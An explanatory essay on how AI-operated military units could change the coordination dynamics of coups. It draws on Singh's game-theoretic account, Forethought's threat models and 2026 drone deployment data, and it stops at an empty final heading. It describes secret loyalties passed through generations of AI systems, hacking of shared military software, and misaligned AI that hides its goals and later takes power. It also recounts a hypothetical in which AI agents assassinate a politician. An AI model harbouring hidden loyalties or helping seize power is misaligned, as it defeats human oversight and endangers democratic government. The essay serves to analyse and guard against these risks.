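# Coups and coordination in armed forces that mix human-crewed and AI-operated units

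## Why does a coup depend on what other units are expected to do?

A coup d'état is an attempt by part of a state's own armed forces or security services to overthrow and replace the government. Coups remain common. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, count eleven in Africa between 2020 and 2025, and Powell and Thyne, two political scientists who keep a worldwide dataset of coups, added an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026. Plotters often start with a small share of the army, and whether they end up governing depends on what the rest does over the next hours or days. The officers of each uncommitted unit have to decide what to do while guessing what the other units will do.

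If armed forces shift to units that AI operates, the shift will take years, during which some of the people who guess what other units will do in a coup will be gone while others are still in place. An AI unit here means one whose systems can carry out a mission without a person operating each of them, so a drone steered by a pilot does not count. A human unit acts only if its soldiers and officers carry out the order. A mixed force contains both kinds of unit. No coup involving AI units is on record, so any account of one has to start from coups by human soldiers.

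### What counts as a coup

In *Seizing Power*, a 2014 study of why some coups succeed and others fail, Naunihal Singh defines a coup attempt as an explicit action by part of the state's military, police or security forces, intended to overthrow the government. The attempt succeeds if it displaces the government for at least a week and the new government is substantively different. The definition, as quoted in Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016), excludes conspiracies, mercenary attacks, popular protests, revolutions, civil wars, lone assassins, and mutinies over grievances such as unpaid wages. It has no minimum death toll, and many coups kill nobody.

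Under this definition, the forces must belong to the state, but the person giving the orders can be anyone. A company executive who turned the army's AI units against the government would be attempting a coup, while one who attacked with a private drone fleet would look more like the leader of a mercenary force.

### Battle, election or coordination game

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) describes three views of coups that Singh compares. In the first, a coup is a battle, which the stronger or more competent side wins. This view is most associated with Edward Luttwak, whose handbook on coups stresses secrecy, speed, intelligence and tactical skill. In the second, a coup is a kind of violent election, in which officers back the side whose cause they share and the more popular side wins. Singh prefers the third view, in which a coup is a coordination game. Officers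 back the side they think most other officers will back, whatever they think of its cause.

Part of Singh's evidence comes from about 300 hours of interviews with coup participants, and his case studies include seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. Most of the Ghanaian officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They joined the likely winner, out of self-interest and out of responsibility for their soldiers. Officers also did so because they feared civil war. In Democracy Paradox's interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh describes officers who backed the side that was starting to win even though they preferred the other, because they put stability first. Such officers worry about repeating the Spanish Civil War, which began with a coup that neither succeeded nor was put down. However, an officer who joined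 the winners has a motive to say afterwards that he did it for his men, and Singh admits that even interviews of around six hours did not let him establish why plotters had acted.

The failure of the Soviet coup of August 1991 is hard to explain by military strength alone. The plotters had the high command behind them and far more force than the defenders of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president. Yeltsin's side spread the message that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them, and the plotters came to doubt that their own soldiers would obey. They called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

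Singh compiled 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, of which 238 succeeded, almost exactly half. He sorted them by whether the plotters came from the top of the military (usually generals), the middle (majors to colonels, who command the fighting units) or the bottom (enlisted men and officers up to captain), and found that higher-ranking plotters succeeded more often. He argues that senior officers have the connections and authority to make a coup look certain to succeed. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) covers 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017 and reports that officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, compared with 29% for all other officers. It divides plotters by political standing rather than rank, so Egypt's 1952 coup falls in the second group even though a general took part.

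Rank may also matter simply because higher officers command more force, as Sutton (2016) points out in *Seizing Power*, a review that takes the title of Singh's book. That would fit the view of coups as battles equally well. Singh could reply that colonels directly command the fighting units, yet do worse than generals. But generals can give colonels orders, so the figures on rank cannot settle the matter alone. Other reviewers question the cases. Orbach complains that seven of the eight Singh studied closely come from Ghana, and adds that ideology shaped coups in Germany and Japan more than Singh allows. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz notes that Ghana's 1967 attempt failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, which seems to show loyalty mattering more than coordination.

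The coordination account is most accurate for the undecided, who make up most of the army in most coups. Force and conviction still determine who is undecided.

### A game with two units

A coordination game is a situation in which each player does best by doing what the others do. Singh uses a version that game theorists call the battle of the sexes, in which the players want to match each other but disagree about which match is better. Take two units of equal strength. The officers of unit A would like the coup to succeed, the officers of unit B would like the government to survive, and both groups care most about not ending up on the losing side of a fight between comrades. With illustrative numbers, where higher is better, the payoffs are:

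| | Unit B backs the coup | Unit B backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit A backs the coup** | A gets 3, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |
| **Unit A backs the government** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

The game has two stable outcomes: both units back the coup, or both back the government. In either outcome, a unit that switched sides alone would reduce its payoff to zero. Which outcome occurs depends on what each unit expects the other to do, because the payoffs do not determine it.

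Suppose B's officers think there is a probability *p* that A will back the coup. Joining the coup is then worth 2*p* to them on average, and backing the government is worth 3(1 − *p*). B will therefore join a coup it dislikes if its officers think A is more than 60% likely to join. The same calculation for A gives a threshold of 40%, so A will stay loyal despite favoring the coup if its officers think B is less than 40% likely to join. Expectations about other units can therefore make an unpopular coup succeed or a popular one fail.

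Stronger convictions change these thresholds. If B's officers valued winning with the coup at only 1, they would need to be more than 75% sure that A would join before joining themselves. If they would rather lose than serve the plotters, they would not join whatever they expected A to do, and for them it would no longer be a coordination game.

If an AI unit replaces unit A and its controller has ordered it to back the coup whatever B does, B's officers can no longer influence it by seeming loyal. If they know its orders, *p* is 1, and they get 2 by joining and nothing by holding out. An AI unit ordered to back the government whatever B does would make loyalty the safe choice for everyone else. In practice, B's officers may not know whose orders the AI unit follows. They would then have to estimate *p* from what they know of its software and who controls it, instead of what they knew of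 the people in unit A, and most infantry officers probably don't know much about either the software or its controller.

### Making a fact

If a coup's outcome depends on what units expect each other to do, the plotters' main task is to change those expectations. Singh calls this "making a fact". The plotters try to convince the other units that the coup has already succeeded. Units that believe this accept the coup, and their acceptance makes it succeed.

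Plotters have usually shaped these expectations through a radio or television broadcast. According to Singh, the broadcast should spend little time on the justice of the cause and should insist that the plotters have won and that the important commanders are with them. The broadcast works partly because it is public. The political science site Good Authority links this side of Singh's argument to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, the condition in which everyone knows something and also knows that everyone else knows it. A colonel who hears the plotters on national radio knows that every other colonel may be listening too, which he could not assume after a private call.

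A senior general may not need the radio, because he can call the top commanders to a meeting, which a captain could hardly do. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, recounts this method from Singh's book. The plotters announce at the meeting that a coup is under way and that everyone present has agreed to it, then wait. Some of the commanders may have supported the coup beforehand, and others may have been vague. When nobody objects, each commander sees that none of the others has objected.

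Plotters can fail at "making a fact", which means convincing other units that the coup has already succeeded. Singh's example is Hugo Chávez's attempt against the Pérez government in Venezuela, which had wide support but put out a garbled message. Turkey in 2016 is harder for Singh to explain, because the plotters did roughly what he would have advised. They seized the state broadcaster, and the coup still failed. President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, all the main opposition parties denounced the coup, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that plotters in a modern country cannot hope to silence the other side, though he still thinks each side has to show early on that the struggle is already decided in its favor. On that reading, the Turkish plotters lost the coordination game, and seizing the broadcaster helped them less than it would have in Ghana in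 the 1970s.

### What AI units change

Plotters have always needed soldiers to cooperate, and this is the basis of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (Forethought, April 2025). The paper argues that military coups are rarely even attempted in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI units built to obey one person would need no persuading, so someone who controlled enough of them could stage a coup without any soldiers' help. The argument concerns fully autonomous systems that can replace soldiers outright, which the paper says would require AI far more capable than what existed when it was written.

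Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, where those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. In the AXRP interview, Davidson explains how a minority can win. If two thirds of the army opposes a coup and every unit in that majority knows that the others do too, a rebel third loses. If the units are unsure of one another, a tenth of the army might be enough, provided it takes the key buildings, threatens the main commanders into silence and meets no visible opposition. By the same reasoning, he says, a plotter might need only 10% of AI units to be secretly loyal, as long as the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

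The precedent of the few battalions is narrower than it may seem, because those coups relied on the rest of the army, which was human, keeping out of the way. With AI units, plotters would not need soldiers to take part in the coup, but they would still need the remaining soldiers to let it happen, unless the AI units were strong enough to win an open fight. It therefore matters whether human officers who reject a coup only refuse to join it or also resist it. Refusal stops a coup if only soldiers can storm the ministry, but it may change nothing if AI units can do so.

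The remaining human units could find themselves in three different positions:

- **Veto.** The human units can make the coup fail, either by withholding a part the plotters need them to play or by resisting.
- **Bypass.** The coup succeeds whatever the human units do.
- **Swing faction.** Neither the plotters nor the government's defenders can win without the human units, so the human units decide the outcome.

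A faction with a veto over a coup can sometimes save the government by doing nothing, but a swing faction has to act, because the government cannot win without it either. A few human brigades might become a swing faction if the AI units were divided, with some obeying the president and others the general staff.

Officers may also be wrong about which position they are in. If they believe the AI units have already decided the outcome, they may stand aside and give up a veto they actually had. That gives plotters a reason to exaggerate how many AI units they control, and AI could help them do it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, which involves no autonomous weapons, most of a country's military relies on the same AI system for strategic advice. A group of officers hacks the system and uses it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded, much as plotters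 have used radio stations to do.

### Who might direct the AI units

Much also depends on who gives the AI units their orders. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to ask that AI units put his orders first. If he then used them to shut down the legislature, human officers would have to move against their own commander in chief to stop him, and he would benefit from the ordinary expectation that everyone obeys. Scholars often call this a self-coup, though not all count it as a coup. Rabinowitz, for example, objects to Singh's classifying a 1975 purge by Ghana's military ruler as a coup.

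An officer who commands AI units is closer to the traditional plotter because he can still call a meeting of commanders. He also does not have to win over his own forces.

A developer would instead get control by building in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone outside the official chain of command. An intruder would break into the systems after the military had fielded them. Forethought warns that if most military AI shares the same software, a few flaws could expose much of it at once, letting an attacker disable some units and take over others. Neither a developer nor an intruder has much standing among human officers, so they would probably find it harder than a general to convince others that the army supports their coup. They might have to rely more on force, or on a friendly general willing to announce the coup.

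The last possibility is that no human is really in charge. Forethought considers AI systems that are misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from the ones their makers intended, and that hide it. A person might use such systems to stage a coup that succeeds at first, but the systems later take power themselves. Human officers who joined because they expected that person to win would have been wrong about who would end up in power.

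## How far have armed forces mixed human and AI units by 2026?

In late 2026, armed forces have very few AI units, so a president, an officer or an intruder would have few to use in a coup. Ukraine, Russia and the United States have large numbers of drones and a growing number of ground robots, but soldiers steer most of them, and each usually needs its own operator.

### Three grades of autonomy

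Armies and manufacturers call very different machines "autonomous." The difference that matters for a coup is what people do once a mission begins.

| Grade | What people do during the mission | Examples in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Remotely piloted** | An operator steers each machine, usually over a video link | Most Ukrainian and Russian drones, and most ground robots in Ukraine |
| **Supervised autonomy** | The machine does part of the job, such as following a route or tracking a target, and a person makes the important decisions | Drones that can finish an attack after losing their link; an American counter-drone turret that needs a person's approval to fire |
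| **Operator-free** | Nobody operates the machine once it has its orders | American ground vehicles in a test against simulated threats |

An AI unit consists only of machines that need no operator, since remotely piloted drones stay on the ground if their pilots refuse to fly them. Whether supervised autonomous machines could count depends on how many each person supervises. If one sergeant supervised fifty drones that found and attacked targets by themselves, a plotter would need to win over only the sergeant, and the unit would be almost an AI unit. Armies are nowhere near that ratio. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that each additional drone generally requires another operator. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, finds that all unmanned systems still need at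 least one pilot and that many need a crew.

So far AI has mostly helped with the last part of an attack, through what engineers call terminal guidance. A pilot picks a target, and if jamming cuts the radio link, the drone keeps flying toward the target by itself. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 each, and Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. American weapons have had similar guidance for decades. Terminal guidance makes an attack more likely to succeed, but a pilot still has to decide to attack.

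### Ukraine's drone branch

In June 2024 Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the military, and a year later it put them under one command with other drone units. ArmyInform's *Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) reports 1.65 million missions and more than 350,000 destroyed targets over the following year. According to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026), the branch struck more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November.

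The branch is small relative to the damage it does. In November 2025, the President of Ukraine's *Development of the Unmanned Systems Forces and Domestic Drone Production* reported that it made up 2% of the armed forces and did 35% of the damage to enemy personnel and other targets. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs* (2026), which reports a June interview with the branch's commander, Robert Brovdi, gives 2.5% of the forces and one third of Russian military losses over the previous year. Also in June, ArmyInform put the branch's share of personnel at 3%.

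If Ukraine's drone branch makes up 2.5% of the military and caused a third of Russian losses, its average member caused about 20 times as many losses as the average member of the rest of the military.

That ratio overstates what the drone crews could do alone. The rest of the military includes cooks, medics and clerks, as well as the infantry who hold the ground in front of the crews. The figures also come from people with reasons to make the branch look good. Brovdi wants it to grow to 5% of the military, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military*. Ukrainian units also earn points for verified missions and can exchange them for new equipment, which rewards effective crews but gives every crew a motive to claim as much as it can.

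Drones are also much less effective in bad weather. *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the branch's daily count of Russian soldiers hit fell from 688 to 437 when Russia attacked under fog on November 13, 2026. A unit's effective force, meaning its actual strength rather than its size, can thus fall by more than a third overnight with no change in its personnel.

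Most of Ukraine's drone power seems to lie outside the drone branch. In January the President of Ukraine (2026) said that drones destroyed more than 80% of enemy targets. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that by September Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defense minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95%. These measures differ, but if the branch does about a third of the damage, crews in other units must do more than half of the damage done by drones. A disloyal commander of the branch would not control most of the country's drones.

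The work also takes a lot of people. Ukraine's military numbers around a million, according to *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026), so the drone branch has perhaps 25,000 to 30,000 members. At 1.65 million missions a year, that is little more than one mission per member per week. Some members are engineers, programmers and analysts who never fly a drone. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and according to Steckler it keeps recruiting because people still outperform the available autonomous systems.

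### Ground robots and assaults without infantry

Ukraine has far fewer robots on the ground than in the air. Jacoby (2026), in *The Next Big Thing in the Ukraine War*, reports a goal of 50,000 ground robots a year, compared with more than 7 million aerial drones. The number of military units using ground robots rose from 117 in January 2026 to 230 in May. By August 20, the robots had carried out more than 100,000 frontline missions.

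Most of those missions involved no fighting. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own robot battalion, about 95% of robot tasks are carrying supplies or evacuating casualties, and 2% are combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. They also carry all of its wounded and dead from the battlefield.

Ukraine has carried out several assaults without infantry. CEPA's *Ukraine's Drone War Comes Down to Earth* describes one of the first, in December 2024, and a later operation near Kupiansk in which ground robots and drones cleared a Russian strongpoint without a Ukrainian soldier entering the battlefield. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat carried an armed robot to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot rolled ashore and opened fire. The robot had AI-assisted targeting, but its machine gun was remotely operated.

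These assaults were almost certainly remotely piloted or supervised. Their crews were out of the line of fire, but they were soldiers who could have refused the order. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) cautions against reading the capture of a position as the arrival of "real-life Terminators". Ukrainian commanders expect robots to reduce the number of people at the front. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands an army corps, told CEPA that wider use could cut the need for frontline infantry by up to 30% this year. The "drone-assault units" that the defense ministry announced in April still include infantry.

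Sources disagree about how well these machines work together. Griessel (2026), in *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*, complains that the robots are hard to operate at scale because manufacturers' designs differ. Bidochko thinks common standards have let more than 200 manufacturers supply robots that increasingly work as one fleet. Both may be right, since Delta, Ukraine's battlefield-management software, can plan and track missions by robots that still need different spare parts. The defense ministry's AI chief, Danylo Tsvok, wants to go further and build a single system to advise human commanders at every level, from frontline units to strategic command, though the commanders would still make the decisions.

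### Russia and China

Russia established its Unmanned Systems Forces in November 2025. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) lists eight brigades with an identified chain of command. Six belong to military districts or the airborne forces. The other two belong to the reserve of the president, who is supreme commander-in-chief, so at least on paper they are outside the regional commands, although people fly their drones.

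Brovdi estimates that Russian drone crews and units passed 100,000 people in spring 2026, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says*. This is an enemy commander's estimate, and it covers more than the new branch. Russia has at least 32 models of ground robot and has used at least 20 in combat. Samuel Bendett, who analyzes Russian military robotics, told Asia Times that Russia probably has fewer ground robots at the front than Ukraine, and that poor communications have limited Russia's use of them.

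The evidence on China is more about its industry than its military units. Chinese drones make up over 80% of the global market, and Ukraine and Russia both rely on Chinese parts. Steckler adds that China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. Such training could help an intruder take over another country's AI units, but it is weak evidence of how many AI units China has.

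### The United States

American forces have been testing robots for breaching, which means clearing a path through mines and obstacles, often under fire. In April 2026, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division sent robots against a mock enemy's defenses while its own soldiers waited (Breaking Defense, *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots*, 2026). Larger trials, called Project Sandhills 2.0, followed in August at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026) describes a Ford F-250 pickup moving an explosive line charge into place. The U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* describes a counter-drone truck that locks onto drones and shoots them down within seconds.

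People kept important parts of the work in trials at Fort Bragg. Soldiers planned the routes of the small drones and operated them, and a counter-drone turret needed human authorization, according to Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*. The self-driving trucks in the trials are harder to classify. A truck that drives itself to an obstacle is nearly operator-free, but placing one charge on a training range is only a small part of a breach. A test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, showed more autonomy. Four ground vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

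Purchases of ground robots are still small. In August 2025 the Army gave three companies about $15.5 million to make squad vehicles drive themselves (John 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). A year later the Marine Corps ordered $20 million worth of autonomous ground vehicles from Overland AI, the company's founders announced (Boots, Bonk and colleagues 2026, *Overland AI Is the First Ground Autonomy Company*). That order is about 0.002% of the roughly $1 trillion that the United States appropriated for defense in 2026. Many American models are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys (Croxton 2026, *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*).

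On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he wants to establish by October 1, 2027 (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs legislation, and its start-up money depends on a bill that may not pass (Myers 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*). The Army has also begun setting up its own command for autonomous systems.

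Hegseth is also introducing new job specialties in each military department. The Army's include "robotics technicians". *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation* (Tucker 2026) reports that the Special Forces' training chief thinks autonomy requires more than drone pilots and mechanics. If the number of robots grows faster than the number of these specialists, a fairly small group of people will understand how the machines work.

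American forces use AI more widely for choosing targets than for operating vehicles. Maven, a targeting system that the United States has used in its war with Iran, initially relied on software that recognizes objects in images. According to a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official cited by Steckler, this software raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. People and conventional forces still carry out the strikes, so Maven is not an AI unit.

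### The work people still do

Units with drones and ground robots depend on people for at least five kinds of work:

- **Tasking.** Commanders decide which missions to run. Before a typical flight by a medium-sized US Army drone, people approve a schedule, assess the risks and brief the mission.
- **Target approval.** A person usually has to authorize an attack. American pilots report waiting five minutes for clearance in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but leaves room to argue about what is appropriate.
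- **Maintenance.** Crews repair and modify robots near the front. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing two to five ground robots a day, and the catapults that launch larger drones break after about twenty launches.
- **Supply.** Soldiers deliver batteries, fuel, ammunition and spare parts, and each new model adds to the list of parts.
- **Communications.** Operators switch between radio, satellite links, fiber-optic cables and relay drones. Many early ground robots had a control range of two to five kilometers, while supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometers through the area that enemy drones watch. Since mid-2026 Russia has also jammed the frequencies that Ukraine's Starlink satellite terminals use.

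People in these jobs might be able to block a coup by refusing to work, depending partly on how long the machines can run without them. A robot with a full battery and its orders can run for a few hours without a mechanic, but a remotely piloted one stops when its operator stops controlling it.

### What slows adoption

Steckler groups the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, fitting new systems into existing units, and the time that human oversight takes. The technical problems are worst for small drones, which cannot carry much computing power. The best object-recognition models perform about 30% worse on hardware that fits on a drone than in the laboratory. Smoke, decoys and a shortage of suitable training data add to these problems.

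Other obstacles would remain even with better software. The US Army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, even though some units found the drones so unhelpful that they left them behind on deployments. The Pentagon began its Replicator program in 2023 and promised several thousand autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. American factories also struggle to make cheap drones without Chinese parts. In 2024 the captain of a warship fighting the Houthis in Yemen postponed an AI software update because he was not sure about using it in combat.

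Some of these obstacles could disappear much faster than others. A country needs years to build factories and train technicians, but its leaders can loosen human oversight with an order. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74%. Steckler wants to modernize testing and oversight rather than abolish them, mainly because soldiers will not use weapons they do not trust. Testing is also one of the few chances to discover that a system obeys the wrong person, so an army that skipped it to get AI units sooner would be more exposed to a coup. A major war would tempt armies to skip testing, since Steckler expects such a war to weaken most of the eight obstacles at once.

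### The distance from a force that could stage a coup

Forethought's argument about coups without soldiers depends on AI systems that can replace soldiers. The chief executive of Ark Robotics, a drone company, estimates that no more than 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. If every unmanned system needs a pilot, as Steckler found, the share is zero. Either way, a plotter using drones or robots in 2026 would need the cooperation of the people who operate them.

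Current robots are also suited to different work from what a coup would require. Ground robots do best on repeated missions with known routes, such as supply runs, but plotters would need machines that could seize a ministry, hold it for days and deal with crowds. They would also have to tell friend from foe, which is already hard at the front and would be harder in a coup, where both sides wear the same uniform and drive the same vehicles.

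A plotter may need fewer people long before he can do without them entirely. If a small drone branch can do a third of an army's damage, winning over its crews would give him far more firepower than winning over the same number of infantry, though that firepower may be less useful in a capital than at the front.

Operator-free units will probably arrive unevenly. Steckler thinks large, expensive aircraft could soon carry the computers and sensors they need for capable autonomy, while small drones still need significant breakthroughs. He suggests the US military may end up with many cheap human-operated drones and far fewer large autonomous ones. The Army plans to assess prototypes of its autonomous breaching vehicles in early 2027 and wants to field autonomous combat vehicles and artillery by fiscal year 2028. Replicator missed its own schedule, but if the Army keeps to this one, the first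 American units that come close to being AI units could appear within about two years.

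## Would the AI units act as one, and could they refuse?

AI units form an AI bloc if they would all take the same side in a coup because they share a model, a command channel or a controller. A plotter who controls what fifty such units share controls all fifty. If the units would split, he has to gain control of them separately, much as he would have to win over fifty battalion commanders. In most of the military coups that Forethought imagines, the AI units act as a bloc. How plausible that is depends on how an army buys, connects and commands them. A bloc that refused the plotter's orders would be useless to him.

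### What would make AI units act together

The units might run the same model. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that its developer adjusts during training, and an army can copy them onto any number of machines. The copies would differ only in the information they receive, while human brigades with identical training still have different officers. Copies given the same order in the same situation will usually respond alike, but a language model's output is partly random. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put the same 278 scenarios to 13 models five times each, and the models repeated their usual choice 92% of the time.

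A shared command channel can make AI units act as one, even if different companies built them. This would happen if one headquarters could reach every unit directly and every unit carried out any order with a valid digital signature. Human brigades also take orders from one headquarters, but those orders pass through officers who can question them or carry them out slowly.

Units that run the same vendor's software also share its flaws, which an intruder could exploit in many units at once. Forethought thinks this could happen if one company's AI systems design most of a country's military systems in a hurry and reuse the same code. The intruder might still not control the units as a bloc if he could only switch them off or if the vendor soon repaired the flaw.

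AI units secretly loyal to the same person would form a bloc that only he knew about. Until he called on them, they would follow their official commanders and pass their tests. Forethought describes how such a loyalty could spread inside an AI company. An executive has the company's AI systems make the next generation loyal to him, and each generation does the same to its successor, until one of them designs software for the military. The military might inspect that software carefully and still miss a loyalty introduced several generations earlier.

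### What would split them

The forces of 2026 already vary in ways that would keep their AI units from all acting as one. More than 200 manufacturers supply Ukraine's ground robots. If each installed its own AI, a plotter who had compromised one company would control only a small part of the fleet. But many manufacturers might buy the same model from one AI company, so there would be far fewer independent AI suppliers than manufacturers. Machines from one manufacturer can also differ because units install updates at different times, so a plotter who knew how one version responded to his orders could not be sure how another would respond.

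AI units running identical software could still end up on opposite sides of a coup if each is loyal only to its own commander. Russia, for example, divides its drone brigades between regional commands and the president's reserve. If these brigades all became AI units with the same software and a regional commander rebelled, his brigade and the president's would receive opposite orders, and both would obey.

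A unit that lost communications would fall back on whatever instructions its designers had given it for that situation. Jamming a plotter's signal would make units that stop when they lose contact useless to him, but units that carry on with their last order would be more useful, since nobody could call them off. AI units, at least those with some freedom to interpret their orders, may also act differently depending on what each can see. Two identical units ordered to protect the government from armed attackers may end up shooting at opposite sides if one can see only the rebels' vehicles and the other only the loyalists'.

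### Do copies of a model coordinate?

Researchers have tested whether copies of a language model coordinate with each other, though not in control of weapons. Cobben and colleagues used a model to write 1,535 scenarios about the risks of AI, each built on one of six standard games. Two players choose between two actions without talking to each other. In the main experiment, both players were copies of the same model, and 15 models took part. Three of the games are about coordination:

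| Game | What the two copies had to do | Average success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordination** | Pick the same option when neither cares which | 80% | 50–92% |
| **Stag hunt** | Both take a risk that pays off only if the other takes it too | 57% | 20–85% |
| **Battle of the sexes** | Pick the same option when each prefers a different one | 47% | 23–68% |

The battle of the sexes is the game units A and B played in the earlier coup example. Players who flipped coins would match 50% of the time. Copies of the same model did slightly worse, probably because each copy often chose the option it preferred. Copies that always did so would never match, because they prefer different options. Two AI units with identical weights could fail in the same way if each favored its own commander.

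Coordination also depended on the order in which the options were listed. In a version of the coordination game that stated the payoffs, copies of the same model matched 85% of the time, but shuffling the options cut this by 10.5 percentage points on average, because many models had been picking whichever option came first. Pairing different models instead of copies reduced the share of best outcomes by only 6 points on average across all the games. An army that bought from several vendors therefore could not assume that their machines would fail to cooperate.

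Outside direction helped the models far more than being copies did. When a trusted mediator privately recommended an action to each player, the share of best outcomes rose 31 points from a baseline of 62%. A mediator does roughly what a headquarters does, which suggests the command channel may unite AI units more than their shared weights do. Letting the players communicate directly sometimes made outcomes worse. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and both lose badly if neither swerves. Crashes rose from 6% to 26% when the players exchanged messages, because a model that expected the other driver to swerve often drove straight.

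An experiment with larger groups more closely resembles how officers watch one another during a coup. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, formed groups of 24 copies of a model, or 48 for one of the models. The copies met in pairs, and each tried to choose the same name as its partner. Over many meetings the groups settled on a shared name, and the process amplified small biases in the individual copies. Ashery and colleagues then added a committed minority that always used a different name, to find how large it had to be to overturn the majority's choice. For a group of 24, they counted the majority as overturned once 95% of the last 72 meetings ended in a match.

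If AI units took cues from one another in this way, a plotter who controlled a few of them might bring over the rest. However, a coup leaves little time for dozens of meetings, and changing a name has no consequences for an AI agent. Neither experiment is strong evidence about weapons, because the participants were general-purpose language models answering questions. Much of the AI in today's drones only recognizes objects or keeps the machine on course, and doesn't predict what other units will do. The experiments do show that models with the same weights can make different choices.

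### The proposal that AI should refuse

One way to stop a plotter from using a bloc of AI units is to build AI that refuses illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that obey it, especially for government work. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to whoever employs them and break the law when doing so is advantageous. In one of the paper's stories, set in 2032, an American president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her election opponent, and they hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Law-following agents would have refused the order. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before governments give agents any power, they should check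 that the agents will obey the law even when instructed to break it.

The lawyers behind the proposal admit that much of it is unfinished. They are unsure which laws should bind AI agents beyond basic ones such as constitutional and criminal law, and they would let agents take some legal risks. Crimes often depend on intent, which courts cannot straightforwardly apply to AI, according to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026).

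In a coup, both sides may also claim to have the law behind them. A president who closes the legislature may have issued an emergency decree, and the general who moves to arrest him may have a court ruling. Forethought gives the example of a military that trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without deciding which comes first, and the robots then carry out some of the head of state's illegal orders. Even a robot that put the law first might struggle to tell a coup from the defense against one, since in both cases an officer sends armored vehicles to a ministry and says that traitors are about to seize it.

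Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Claude should behave. Like Forethought, Anthropic worries that AI could replace the people whose cooperation plotters need. It therefore asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power requires, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. Helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate military control is one of the few things Claude must never do. In less flagrant cases, Claude has to judge whether the process is fair, whether anyone can hold the people involved to account, and whether they are acting openly.

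*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a commentary in the California Law Review, treats this encouragement of refusal as the most striking part of the constitution. The absolute rules, however, restrict only what Claude itself does and don't require it to prevent others from doing the same thing. An AI unit that followed only these rules would refuse to join a coup but would not resist it.

### How often do models refuse?

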